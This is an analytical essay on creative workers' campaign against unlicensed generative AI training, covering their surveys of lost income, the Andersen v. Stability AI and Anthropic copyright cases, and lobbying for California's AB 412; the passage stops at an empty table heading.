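# The artists' movement against generative AI and its political influence

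## What creative workers object to and what they demand

The artists' movement against generative AI is a loose alliance of illustrators, concept artists, photographers, musicians, writers and performers, along with their unions and trade bodies. It took shape in late 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney reached a mass public. Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video after learning patterns from very large collections of existing works, called training data. Much of this data came from the open web, without permission from the copyright owners or payment to them. Members have since sued AI companies, lobbied legislatures, signed petitions and bargained through unions. Their main objection is to this unlicensed training, but many also fear losing their work to the software, which licensing would not prevent.

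### Training and copyright

An image generator like Stable Diffusion learns from pictures paired with captions. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture and has the model, a very large set of adjustable numbers, estimate that noise using the caption as a hint. The program compares the estimate with the noise it added, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next picture. After a huge number of these steps, the model can start from pure noise and remove it in stages, guided by a user's written description (the prompt), until a new picture remains.

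Karla Ortiz, a concept artist on Marvel films such as *Black Panther* and *Doctor Strange*, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that Stable Diffusion and Midjourney used a dataset of 5.8 billion image-and-text pairs that LAION, a non-profit, had gathered from the web (*Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz*, 2023). She found almost all of her fine art in the dataset. She also said that a model cannot create anything it has not seen in training, which goes too far. The study she cites on copying, by researchers at the University of Maryland and New York University, estimated that 1.88% of outputs closely reproduced training images. The researchers searched less than 0.06% of the training data, so the true share is probably higher, but the result does not suggest that most outputs are copies.

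The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* explains that copyright protects the creative expression in a particular work, not the facts it contains. Copyright doesn't protect a style either. The children's illustrator Chris Haughton got Midjourney to draw a squirrel in his style, and the cover of his book *A Bit Lost* appeared 88 times in one training dataset, according to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*. The imitation may be what hurts him commercially, but the copies give him the better legal argument. This is largely why the movement talks much more about training than about imitation.

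In the United States, AI companies answer that training is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Arguments about lost income fall under the fourth factor.

Outside the courts, much of the dispute is about defaults. Under an opt-out rule, developers may train on a work unless the rightsholder objects. Under an opt-in rule, they must get permission first. *A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to licensing online content in general. Ortiz argued for opt-in. She said that a picture's influence cannot be reliably removed from a trained model, so an objection often comes too late, and that nobody can monitor every company that might be using their work. Ed Newton-Rex,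 a composer who spent more than a decade in AI music companies, gave British peers two further reasons, recorded in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI and copyright* (2025). Choirs buy his sheet music, perform it and broadcast the recordings without consulting him, so he has no chance to opt those recordings out. And when he ran an opt-out scheme at an AI company, fewer than 10% of the people entitled to use it did so, which he attributes to missed emails and confusion. Some of the rest may not have minded, and the figure doesn't distinguish them from people who missed the chance to object, but it does show that the default settles the outcome for most works.

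### Consent, credit and compensation

Ortiz summed up the complaint in a phrase that campaigners still use: AI companies took artists' work without "consent, credit, or compensation".

In April 2022, Ortiz came across a website called Weird and Wonderful AI Art, which displayed synthetic "studies" in the manner of named artists, some of them her friends. None of the artists she contacted had heard of it. They asked the site's operators to remove those who did not want to take part and got no reply. Ortiz also objects to the lack of consent at companies with a better claim to their pictures. Adobe said it had trained its Firefly generator on its own stock library, openly licensed content and out-of-copyright works. Ortiz replied that contributors to the stock library had never had the chance to opt in.

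The demand for credit centers on the use of artists' names. By December 2022, users had typed the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski into image generators about 400,000 times, which Ortiz described as one of the lower estimates. She argued that a search engine leads someone who types an artist's name to that artist's work and contact details, whereas a generator supplies a substitute for a fee and leaves the artist out.

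On compensation, she argued that companies had raised billions on models built from work they hadn't paid for, and that the people who made it now had to compete with those models. She asked Congress to reaffirm that copyright requires a human author, to let agencies require disclosure of training data and restrict its use, and to let people sue for statutory damages if developers had used their work without consent. She was already a plaintiff in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the first big artists' lawsuit. She said twice that she was not opposed to AI itself.

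In the same testimony, Ortiz said that no human being can outcompete a system that produces "good enough" pictures cheaply and in enormous volume, a complaint that would apply even if the system's makers had licensed every image. Fair Trade Music International's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* reports a forecast for music and film by CISAC, the international federation of royalty-collecting societies, which separates losses from unpaid use of existing works from losses caused by AI output replacing human work. CISAC put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028, and expected AI music to reach about 60% of the revenues of music libraries, which sell ready-made tracks for film and advertising. Licence fees would compensate for the first kind of loss and might reduce the second, but they would have to be large to make up for a composer's lost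 commissions.

### The evidence of lost income

Five British organisations launched a joint report, *Brave New World? Justice for Creators in the Age of AI*, on 29 January 2026. They were the actors' union Equity, the Society of Authors, and the professional associations of illustrators, photographers and independent musicians. According to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*, the five together represent more than 80,000 people. The report compiles the organisations' own member surveys and other published material, according to the press release for the Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026). It was also openly a lobbying document. Isabelle Doran, head of the photographers' association, told a meeting in Parliament that the organisations wanted their evidence out before the government published its own report in March (The Freelance, *‘No means no’*, 2026).

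Among authors, 86% said AI had already reduced their earnings and 57% said their career was no longer sustainable. Among literary translators, 43% reported lower earnings and 36% reported cancelled or redirected commissions. For illustrators in the Society of Authors, the figures were 37% and 26%. Theatre Full Stop's *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators* describes a survey the Society ran in January 2024 with the same figures for lost commissions, so those figures seem to have been two years old when the report came out. The Society had asked 12,500 members, as well as other authors, and got 787 replies. People who have lost work have more reason than others to answer such a survey.

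The most repeated figure, that 99% of creators say developers have scraped their work without consent, is even less reliable. Wiggin reports it for about 10,000 creators across the professions, while Doran reports it only for her own members. In either case, it mostly measures what creators believe, because few developers disclose what they trained on.

The photographers' association surveyed its members in 2025 and 2026. Both times, 58% said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI, while the average reported loss rose from £14,000 to about £35,000. About 600 of 3,000 members answered the second survey, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), and they also reported that their income had risen by 10% on the year. The reported losses and the higher income can both be true if "loss" means work they believe they would otherwise have had,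 but the loss is then an estimate rather than a figure from their accounts.

Some of the published loss figures are wrong. The association's press release says income is "down by 142%", which appears to be the growth in reported losses, mislabelled. PetaPixel gives a total loss of £1,012 million, about ten times what 3,000 members would lose at £34,900 each. Doran's own total, £104 million, is arithmetically right but assumes that members who didn't reply lost as much as those who did. She then applied the same average loss to all of Britain's roughly 50,000 professional photographers and got £1.745 billion. By her own figures the typical photographer turns over about £38,000, so that estimate implies that a typical photographer lost more than nine tenths of their business to AI.

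University researchers, who have less of a stake in the answer, also find reported losses, though fewer. Clementine Collett at Cambridge surveyed 258 published novelists and 74 agents, editors and other insiders. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 39% of the novelists said AI had already cut their income, often from the side jobs that pay for novel-writing. That is less than half the share in the authors' figure above.

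Creative workers' incomes were also falling before generative AI became widely available. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, found that the median earnings of British visual artists had fallen by almost half in real terms since 2010, to £12,500. Image generators were not commercially available for most of that period. Authors' incomes were falling at an accelerating rate by 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected them, according to the University of Glasgow's *Future of UK’s writing profession is under threat*. A survey that asks people only whether they earn less will therefore count some of this existing decline as an effect of AI.

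Studies of freelance platforms come closer to showing cause and effect. Economists sort job posts or contracts from a site such as Upwork by how well AI can do the task, then check whether the more exposed kinds declined relative to the rest after a particular tool came out. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a 17% drop in postings for image creation. *AI and jobs* (2025), a literature review, reports double-digit declines in graphic design and 3D modelling after the release of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2. These two findings may well come from the same study. Hui and colleagues (2024) found that freelancers in design, image editing and art lost jobs and pay.

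Skill does not seem to protect people much. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) cites research in which top-rated freelancers fared no better than others and may have fared worse. However, according to *AI and jobs*, the effects on high-quality workers were not always statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues (2023), by contrast, found that ChatGPT reduced demand in some freelance markets but saw no such effect on image work. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) treats the conflict between this result and the contrary one as a sign that these effects are hard to measure at a fine grain. Liu and colleagues suggested that the image tools of the time were too narrow in scope. If that was the reason, the finding is out of date, because the tools have improved a great deal since. On balance, the platform evidence points to a fall in demand for commissioned images,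 probably of between a tenth and a fifth in the first years. This evidence covers only online freelancing, where jobs are short and clients can switch quickly, so the effect on staff jobs at studios and publishers could be quite different.

Interviews help explain why many artists use the tools they resent. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi platform freelancers. Of the 11 who worked in design and media, 10 used generative AI and 7 said it was replacing work. One graphic designer said a logo used to take three to five days and now takes AI 15 minutes at most. *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026), a CNN story published by BNN Bloomberg, draws on interviews with more than a dozen artists and describes AI images taking business from them on those sites.

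The big early forecasts are little help in judging this. In her 2023 testimony, Ortiz cited an estimate by Goldman Sachs economists that generative AI could diminish or eliminate 300 million full-time jobs, and she compared it with a total of about 333 million in the United States and the European Union. The estimate covers all kinds of work and includes jobs that shrink as well as jobs that disappear, so a fall in freelance postings for logos and illustrations cannot confirm or refute it.

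### The Statement on AI Training

Newton-Rex founded Jukedeck, an early AI music company, sold it to ByteDance, and later led the audio team at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. His team built Stable Audio, a music generator trained on licensed songs whose rightsholders shared the revenue. He resigned in late 2023 after Stability told the US Copyright Office that AI development was fair use. In *Why I just resigned from my job in generative AI*, he based his objection on the fourth fair use factor. He argued that generators can make works that compete with the ones they learned from, so he could not see how the copying could qualify. Newton-Rex still called himself a supporter of generative AI in the letter, and he later founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies models whose developers did not train on copyrighted work without permission.

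On 22 October 2024 Ed Newton-Rex published a one-sentence petition against training generative AI on creative works without a licence. It calls the practice a "major, unjust threat" to the livelihoods of those who made the works and says that nobody should be allowed to do it. Anyone can sign the petition, and signing carries no further commitment. It opened with 10,000 names and had more than 25,000 two days later, according to Farfan's *25K+ Artists Decry “Unlicensed Use of Creative Works” to Train AI* (2024). NISO's *On the Topic of Training Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counted 28,542 by the end of October. Publishers Weekly put the total at nearly 50,000 when Newton-Rex spoke at a publishers' forum in Washington in 2025. King's College London's profile page *Ed Newton-Rex*, online in March 2026, gives the latest figure as "more than 50,000". About half the names arrived in the first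 two days, and the count has barely moved since 2025.

The signatories' names attracted attention, and The Art Newspaper (2024) listed Kazuo Ishiguro, Julianne Moore, Kevin Bacon and all five members of Radiohead among them. Although the petition was about individual livelihoods, companies and trade groups also signed. Publishers Weekly's *Publishers Sign Petition Condemning Theft by AI Companies* (2024) named the Association of American Publishers, and Penguin Random House told its authors that it had joined in *PRH Joins Worldwide Coalition Condemning Unlicensed Use of Creative Works* (2024). Universal Music Group and other record companies signed too.

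Newton-Rex argues for the petition by saying that AI companies need people, computing power and data, but expect the data for free. He says they spend up to $1 million on an engineer and up to $1 billion on a model. The unfairness is hard to dispute, but paying for the data could cost more than his argument suggests. He told the Lords committee that HarperCollins had licensed books to AI companies for $5,000 each, and that several developers had trained on Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books. At that price, licensing Books3 would cost close to $1 billion, about the same as his upper figure for a model. A revenue share like the one he arranged for Stable Audio would avoid the upfront bill, and most books would surely cost less than $5,000 to license. But whether companies could easily afford to pay depends heavily on the price, which the petition doesn't mention.

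The statement also doesn't specify who gets to grant the licence. A record label or publisher often holds the copyright and can sign a deal that the musician or author never saw. In June 2026 an international coalition of artists' groups demanded that AI deals require musicians' own consent (Houghton, 2026, *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals*). *Brave New World?* raises a similar concern about opaque deals in which powerful intermediaries keep most of the money. Reema Selhi of DACS, which manages rights for 150,000 visual artists, told the Lords committee that agreements between image banks and AI companies often pay for access to files and metadata, and that many artists receive nothing from them. A licensing deal ends the grievance of a company that signed the statement, but it may not end that of an artist whose work the company owns.

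Artists disagree about whether they want to license their work. In a DACS survey of 1,000 artists, 84% said they would do so if paid. In the photographers' survey of January 2026, 89.9% said they were not interested in licensing their images for machine learning. The DACS question specified payment, which probably explains part of the gap, and the DACS survey was also earlier.

Creative workers also object to being replaced. The signatories blame *unlicensed* training for the threat to livelihoods, but the platform studies measure what happened after generators came out, and clients can stop commissioning logos whether or not the software was trained on licensed work. The wording let people who want payment sign alongside people who want the technology gone, and it doesn't show how many are in each group. Newton-Rex has since written about jobs more generally. King's lists his article for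 *The Guardian* on Silicon Valley's ambition to replace all jobs.

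## What the artists' lawsuits have achieved

Visual artists went to court before most other creative workers, but nearly four years later their main case has not reached a hearing on fair use. Book authors who sued later have won a $1.5 billion settlement. The difference comes mostly from where the AI companies got their copies of the works and whether the owners had registered their copyrights, neither of which has much to do with how AI affects anyone's livelihood.

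### Andersen v. Stability AI

In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, the illustrator Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, an art-sharing site with its own image generator. They filed a proposed class action, seeking to represent everyone in the same position. The case can proceed as a class action only if a judge certifies that the claims have enough in common.

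Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI* lists the original claims. The artists alleged that the companies had trained on billions of scraped images without permission, and that pictures generated "in the style" of an artist also infringed copyright. They brought claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing information such as a credit or signature. They also sued for misuse of their names, unfair competition and breach of DeviantArt's privacy policies.

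On 30 October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed nearly all of the artists' claims, mostly with permission to try again. He kept only Andersen's claim that Stability had copied her registered works for training. Ortiz and McKernan lost their copyright claims because they had not registered their works with the US Copyright Office, which the owner of an American work must do before suing. The artists had conceded that a generated picture was unlikely to closely match any one training image, which made it hard to argue that every output infringed.

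The amended complaint, filed a month later, added seven artists, including Greg Rutkowski, and a fourth defendant, Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion. It also cited a boast by Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them.

On 12 August 2024 Orrick let copyright claims proceed against all four companies, including a claim that Stability had induced other people to infringe. He also kept two claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute: that it had falsely implied artists' endorsement by publishing their names in a list of styles, and that its product imitated their distinctive look. He dismissed the DMCA claims, along with those for unjust enrichment and for breach of contract by DeviantArt. Other artists have also had difficulty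 with DMCA claims. According to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*, a judge dismissed a 3D artist's proposed class action on similar grounds but allowed the artist to amend it.

The artists celebrated the August ruling, but it settled less than the headlines suggested. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they amount to a plausible claim.

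The case then slowed down. Orrick had set a trial for 8 September 2026, but it was replaced by a summary judgment hearing on 4 November 2026. In February 2026 he moved the hearing to 17 February 2027 at the artists' request, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 he moved it again, to 29 September 2027. The artists asked for that delay too, and Stability AI opposed it. PayAuthors calls it an extension of roughly three months, but the dates it gives are more than seven months apart.

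The artists probably wanted more time for their experts. Opening expert reports were due on 9 October 2026, and the new order postponed them to 8 December. Both sides must file motions on class certification and summary judgment by 17 June 2027, and there is no trial date. Orrick wrote that he did "not expect to grant any further continuances".

### Whether a model is a copy

Two of the theories that survived in 2024 concern the finished model. The first is that Stable Diffusion is itself an infringing copy, because the numbers that make it up embody the artists' pictures in altered form. The second, which follows from the first, is that a company distributing the model is also distributing the pictures. Orrick found both plausible, but said they depend on whether the model contains the protected works in some form, a question he left for summary judgment.

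US law defines a copy as an object from which someone can perceive or reproduce a work, using a machine if necessary. The artists therefore have to show that the model's numbers hold enough of a particular picture for the software to reproduce it, but they don't have to find a picture file inside the model.

Mostaque's boast can't be literally true. Two gigabytes spread over the 5.8 billion pictures in the dataset comes to about a third of a byte each, and a single letter of text normally takes a whole byte. But a model doesn't retain every picture equally well, and it may keep a close likeness of one that appears hundreds of times in the training data while keeping almost nothing of one that appears once. That would fit the study of copying that Ortiz cited.

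This complicates a class action. If retention varies from picture to picture, proof about Andersen's cartoons may show little about another artist's paintings, and the companies will surely argue this when they oppose certification. The simpler claim, that developers copied pictures in order to train, largely avoids the problem because they had to download every picture they used. However, the companies' fair use defence is also strongest for that copying. The model theory matters because it might survive a ruling that training is fair use, and because US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which for Stability could mean the model itself.

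The High Court in London has already rejected a version of this theory. Getty Images, the picture agency, sued Stability AI in Britain as well as in the United States. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any had taken place in the UK. It still argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into the UK. The judge rejected this argument in November 2025, finding that the model did not store Getty's photographs. Getty did win a narrow trademark claim over generated versions of its watermark.

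Getty took the copyright question to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. An English decision wouldn't bind Judge Orrick, and the statutes differ, but the technical evidence about what the model retains would be much the same. Getty's separate American case is moving even more slowly than the artists', with a trial date of 18 January 2028, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025).

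### Leverage before judgment

A lawsuit can put pressure on a company long before anyone wins it, partly through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Discovery is often the only way to find out what a developer trained on, a situation California's AB 412 aimed to change.

Evidence from one lawsuit can also lead to another. *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by book authors, produced evidence about how Meta had obtained its training data. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this evidence appears to have alerted producers of adult films, who then sued Meta over at least 2,396 of their movies.

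Discovery has limits, though. Midpage's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025) summarises a June 2025 order that seems to have treated training data as unnecessary for the Lanham Act claims, since a court can judge those from the outputs alone. Plaintiffs can also face discovery. In the suit that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. brought against Midjourney, a judge told the studios to hand over some information about how they use AI themselves, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*.

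The greater threat is statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of what the owner lost. They range from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A large AI company can easily pay that for one work, but a certified class can cover hundreds of thousands of works.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case against the maker of the Claude models, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. He then certified a class. The *Order on Class Certification* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California is based on Anthropic's downloading of books from pirate libraries, and the grievance it describes does not include lost commissions or competing AI books. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work according to AI Law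 Wiki, which implies about 500,000 works. For that many works, statutory damages would have started at $375 million and could in theory have reached $75 billion, so the company had good reason to settle even if it thought the worst case very unlikely.

Campaigners sometimes cite the settlement as proof that AI companies can be made to pay for training. I don't think it shows that.

Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training, so the payment was for piracy. A company that buys the books it trains on can avoid that liability. The settlement covers only conduct up to 25 August 2025 and leaves authors free to sue over future training and over outputs. It also requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not the models.

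The artists in *Andersen* have a weaker bargaining position. The image companies took their pictures mainly from public web pages rather than pirate libraries, and the court has not certified a class. Any large settlement offer would most likely come after the September 2027 hearing.

### Who gets paid

A judge gave the Anthropic settlement final approval in July 2026 and set aside about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. The lawyers' share is just under 7% of the fund and leaves about $2,800 per work before other costs. For most trade books, the author and publisher split the payment evenly by default, so an author might receive around $1,400. Even the full $3,000 per work, before fees, is less than HarperCollins got for each book it licensed voluntarily.

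Many authors got nothing from the settlement because it covers only books that their owners had registered with the Copyright Office in time. Anthropic had downloaded about seven million copies of books, and the 500,000 works the settlement pays for are a small fraction of those, even allowing for duplicates.

In the United States, copyright owners can generally claim statutory damages only if they registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication. This rule hurts illustrators more than almost anyone. Publishers routinely register each book, but an illustrator may post hundreds of pictures a year and register none of them. Registering them now wouldn't bring statutory damages for copying that began in 2022. Foreign artists can sue without registering, but they face the same limit on damages. Artists who didn't register in time can still claim their actual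 losses or the infringer's profits, but the share of either attributable to one picture among billions may be too small to interest a lawyer.

Companies with large catalogues are in a much better position. Evox Productions, a car photography business, has sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt over at least 100,000 photographs, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. If Evox registered the photographs in time and a court counts each as a separate work, the minimum statutory damages would be $75 million.

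The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, makes a broader version of this point. *EFF to Courts* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) argues that using copyright to protect existing gatekeepers and the profits of huge rightsholders helps neither the public nor individual artists. It compares the alarm over AI with earlier alarms over the video recorder, the gramophone and the camera, and points out that photography led to new kinds of work, such as photojournalism. The EFF's *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* (McSherry and Noble, 2026) adds that a narrower fair use rule would affect researchers, journalists and people with disabilities, none of whom are parties to these cases.

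The payments so far support the EFF's claim about who gains most. But artists wouldn't necessarily be better off if the companies won, since an unregistered illustrator would get nothing from that either. Creative workers' unions have also sided against the companies. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and both Writers Guilds filed a brief against OpenAI in the New York litigation, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

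### The argument over market harm

That litigation combines about a dozen suits by authors and news publishers, and it may produce the most important American ruling yet on AI training. In September 2026, both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide fair use without a trial. He accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, including one supporting OpenAI that Midjourney and Runway joined. Both companies are defendants in *Andersen*, so they presumably expect the ruling to affect that case.

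The plaintiffs' side relies on two kinds of market harm, one of which is lost licence fees. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' group, argues that a robust market for training licences already exists and that unlicensed copying damages it. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), a law professor's submission that favours fair use, replies that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses, meaning uses with a new purpose, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. The plaintiffs' argument is circular in that developers owe a fee only if the law requires a licence. But the licensing deals media companies have signed make it harder to claim that no market can exist.

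The other harm is market dilution, in which AI systems flood the market with competing works. On this theory, the harm counts against fair use even when no single output copies anything. This is the closest copyright law comes to the artists' complaint about being replaced. Judge Vince Chhabria raised the theory in *Kadrey v. Meta* in June 2025 and suggested that it would often make training unlawful. He still ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered hardly any evidence of such harm, so his remarks on dilution don't bind other courts. A hearing on a remaining claim, about Meta's sharing of pirated books, is scheduled for 25 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026).

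On 1 September 2026 the US Justice Department sided with OpenAI by filing a statement of interest, a brief the government can submit in a case to which it is not a party. According to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), the department's lawyers called the dilution argument "deeply flawed". They argued that a court should judge outputs separately from training, and that a new work in the same genre causes no harm that copyright recognises unless it is substantially similar to the original.

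The rest of the brief is mostly about policy. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the lawyers warned that only the largest technology companies could afford licence fees, and that paid licensing would put American firms behind foreign rivals. In a footnote, they took no position on whether a licensing system would be financially feasible, which seems inconsistent with the first warning. They also dismissed the contrary view of Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office.

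The *New York Times* replied that the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against American creators, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). In a formal response, described in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026), the news publishers then asked Stein to give the brief no weight because the government had filed it before seeing the evidence and had not engaged with the Copyright Office's 2025 report on training. They also said the brief departed from a March 2026 White House framework that encouraged licensing, and that licence fees are small compared with what developers spend. Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the government's brief surprised key agencies, so it may not reflect a settled view across the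 government.

Sag's blog post *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* called the brief a huge victory for OpenAI but noted that the judge is free to ignore it. Sag agrees with the department that copyright protects expression and does not shield authors from competition. Writing for the Authors Alliance, Kang (2026) adds in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that a dilution rule would not stay confined to AI. Authors constantly learn from books in their genre and then compete with them, and this seems to be the most serious objection to the theory. The plaintiffs' best answer is that no human author can produce millions of competing works, but a court would have to decide how many are too many.

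The Justice Department's argument also fits image generators less well than chatbots. Its lawyers wrote about language models, which can edit an email or translate a passage as well as write a story. An image generator mostly makes pictures, and many of its customers would otherwise have bought pictures from artists like those whose work it was trained on.

A recent appeal ruling gives the artists some help on this point. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit upheld a judgment against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to build a competing research tool. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision as a disservice to fair use. The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but lawyers expect plaintiffs to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately,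 according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The artists can argue that an image generator competes with illustrators much as ROSS competed with Westlaw, though the companies can answer that ROSS is a poor comparison because a generator makes new pictures for a very wide range of purposes.

Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reports that American courts had still not settled the question by 5 November 2026. Rightsholders have kept suing in the meantime, and Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new AI copyright suits that month.

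If dilution counts, the artists in *Andersen* can point to the studies of freelance platforms, which may be better evidence than the authors had in *Kadrey*. The companies will reply that licensed models might have taken the same work. Stein will probably rule before Orrick hears these arguments in September 2027, but a New York decision won't bind a judge in California.

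## What lobbying has won and lost in the United States and Britain

Creative workers' organisations have also lobbied to change the law, or to stop governments from changing it in AI companies' favour. In Britain they helped defeat a copyright exception that the government had said it preferred. In California, a bill to help artists find out whether developers had used their work won every vote on its merits, then failed in a committee that gave no reason. The laws they have succeeded in passing mostly concern performers' voices and likenesses rather than the training of AI models.

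### The Concept Art Association in Washington

The Concept Art Association is an advocacy group for artists who work in entertainment, and Karla Ortiz sat on its board. In December 2022 it began a crowdfunding appeal to take the artists' case to Washington. It raised $285,560 from about 5,100 donations averaging roughly $56, according to the association's *Protecting Artists from AI Technologies*. The biggest item in its budget was $187,500 a year for a full-time lobbyist, and Cindi Merifield of R2P Strategies led the lobbying.

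The Association gained a lot of access for the money. Within a year, it had joined meetings with the offices of more than a dozen members of Congress from both parties, and with the head of the Copyright Office and officials at the Federal Trade Commission. About 80 members of Congress, staff and others came to watch Ortiz and two colleagues demonstrate their work. The Association says its meetings with Senator Chris Coons led to Ortiz's invitation to testify in July 2023.

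Two of the results it lists concern the wording of policy. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, published a framework for AI legislation in June 2023 that included a line about supporting creators "by addressing copyright concerns". Merifield had met his staff beforehand and arranged a call between them and the artists. Representative Ted Lieu was drafting a bill to create a national AI commission, and the Association says he adopted its suggestions to limit the seats any one industry could hold and to guarantee one for the creative community.

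Neither Schumer's framework nor Lieu's bill became law. The framework was a statement of aims, and the bill expired with that Congress in January 2025. Even if the bill had passed, its commission could only have made recommendations. It is unclear how much the Association influenced the line in Schumer's framework, since other copyright groups were at the same meeting with his staff. The wording in Lieu's bill is more specific, so it is more likely to be the Association's doing, but the only evidence is the Association's own account.

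The Association's budgets for its first two years total about $553,000, nearly twice what the appeal raised, so these donations alone could not have paid for both years. Its published account stops in late 2023 and doesn't show how long it kept a lobbyist in Washington. The Association was still active in 2026, when it was co-sponsoring a bill in California.

### California's AB 412

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 412 in February 2025. Its sponsors, the outside groups promoting it, were the Concept Art Association, the National Association of Voice Actors and SAG-AFTRA. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the bill also had the support of the state's labour federation, the California Democratic Party, the western branch of the Writers Guild and more than 23,000 individuals.

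The bill would have given copyright owners a way to ask whether a developer had used their work, without forbidding training or requiring payment for it. Anyone offering a generative model commercially in California would have had to accept requests through a website. An owner would send proof of identity and the registration numbers of one or more works, and the developer would have 30 days to search its training data and reply with a list of any it found. The search would have had to catch altered copies, such as cropped or resized pictures, using tools like content fingerprints, which are short codes that are similar for near-identical pictures.

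An owner who got no answer could sue for the greater of $1,000 per violation or actual damages. Each day past the 30-day deadline counted as a new violation, so a developer that answered one request 100 days late could have owed $100,000.

According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, without the bill an artist could find out whether a developer had used a particular work only by suing. That isn't quite true of open datasets such as LAION's, where Ortiz found her own paintings. But the bill was aimed at developers that keep their data private, and it exempted models trained entirely on data that anyone can download for free.

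Its main weakness for visual artists was that it covered only works registered with the Copyright Office, along with some old sound recordings. Illustrators who had never registered anything would have had no right to an answer, and they generally can't claim statutory damages in court either.

Opponents of California's AB 412 included the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups, but also non-industry groups such as the EFF, Creative Commons and Public Knowledge. They mainly argued that nobody could comply. Joe Mullin of the EFF wrote in *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (Techdirt, 2026) that the bill demanded information that often does not exist. A registration number identifies a record at the Copyright Office, but it doesn't show a developer what the picture looks like. The bill also barred developers from requiring a copy good enough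 to train on.

"Impossible" seems too strong a word for matching pictures. Developers could have asked for other information they reasonably needed, and a small, low-quality copy would probably have been enough to match most images. Search engines already match pictures against billions of others. Matching a short passage of text or a few seconds of sound would be harder, and a small company would find any such system expensive. The duty to search covered only records the developer still held, so developers would not have had to reconstruct lost data, but they would have had a reason to delete data they might otherwise have kept.

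A coalition of opponents warned that people could claim ownership, and therefore penalties, as soon as they posted a comment on a web page, but the registration requirement largely rules this out. The coalition's objection to the daily penalties was stronger, because a technical delay could have made them very large. It also argued that federal copyright law overrode the bill. The Judiciary Committee's staff thought a direct conflict unlikely but said it was unknown whether a court would find an implied one.

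The Senate's privacy committee amended the bill significantly to address the technical objections, and in June 2026 Bauer-Kahan agreed to require owners to give a developer 30 days' notice before suing, so that the developer had time to fix the problem. This made honest mistakes much less risky for developers, but it may also have let them ignore requests until an owner threatened to sue.

These concessions did not win over the opponents, but the bill kept passing. The table shows its progress, taken from LegiScan's *CA AB412* (2025).

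| Date | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
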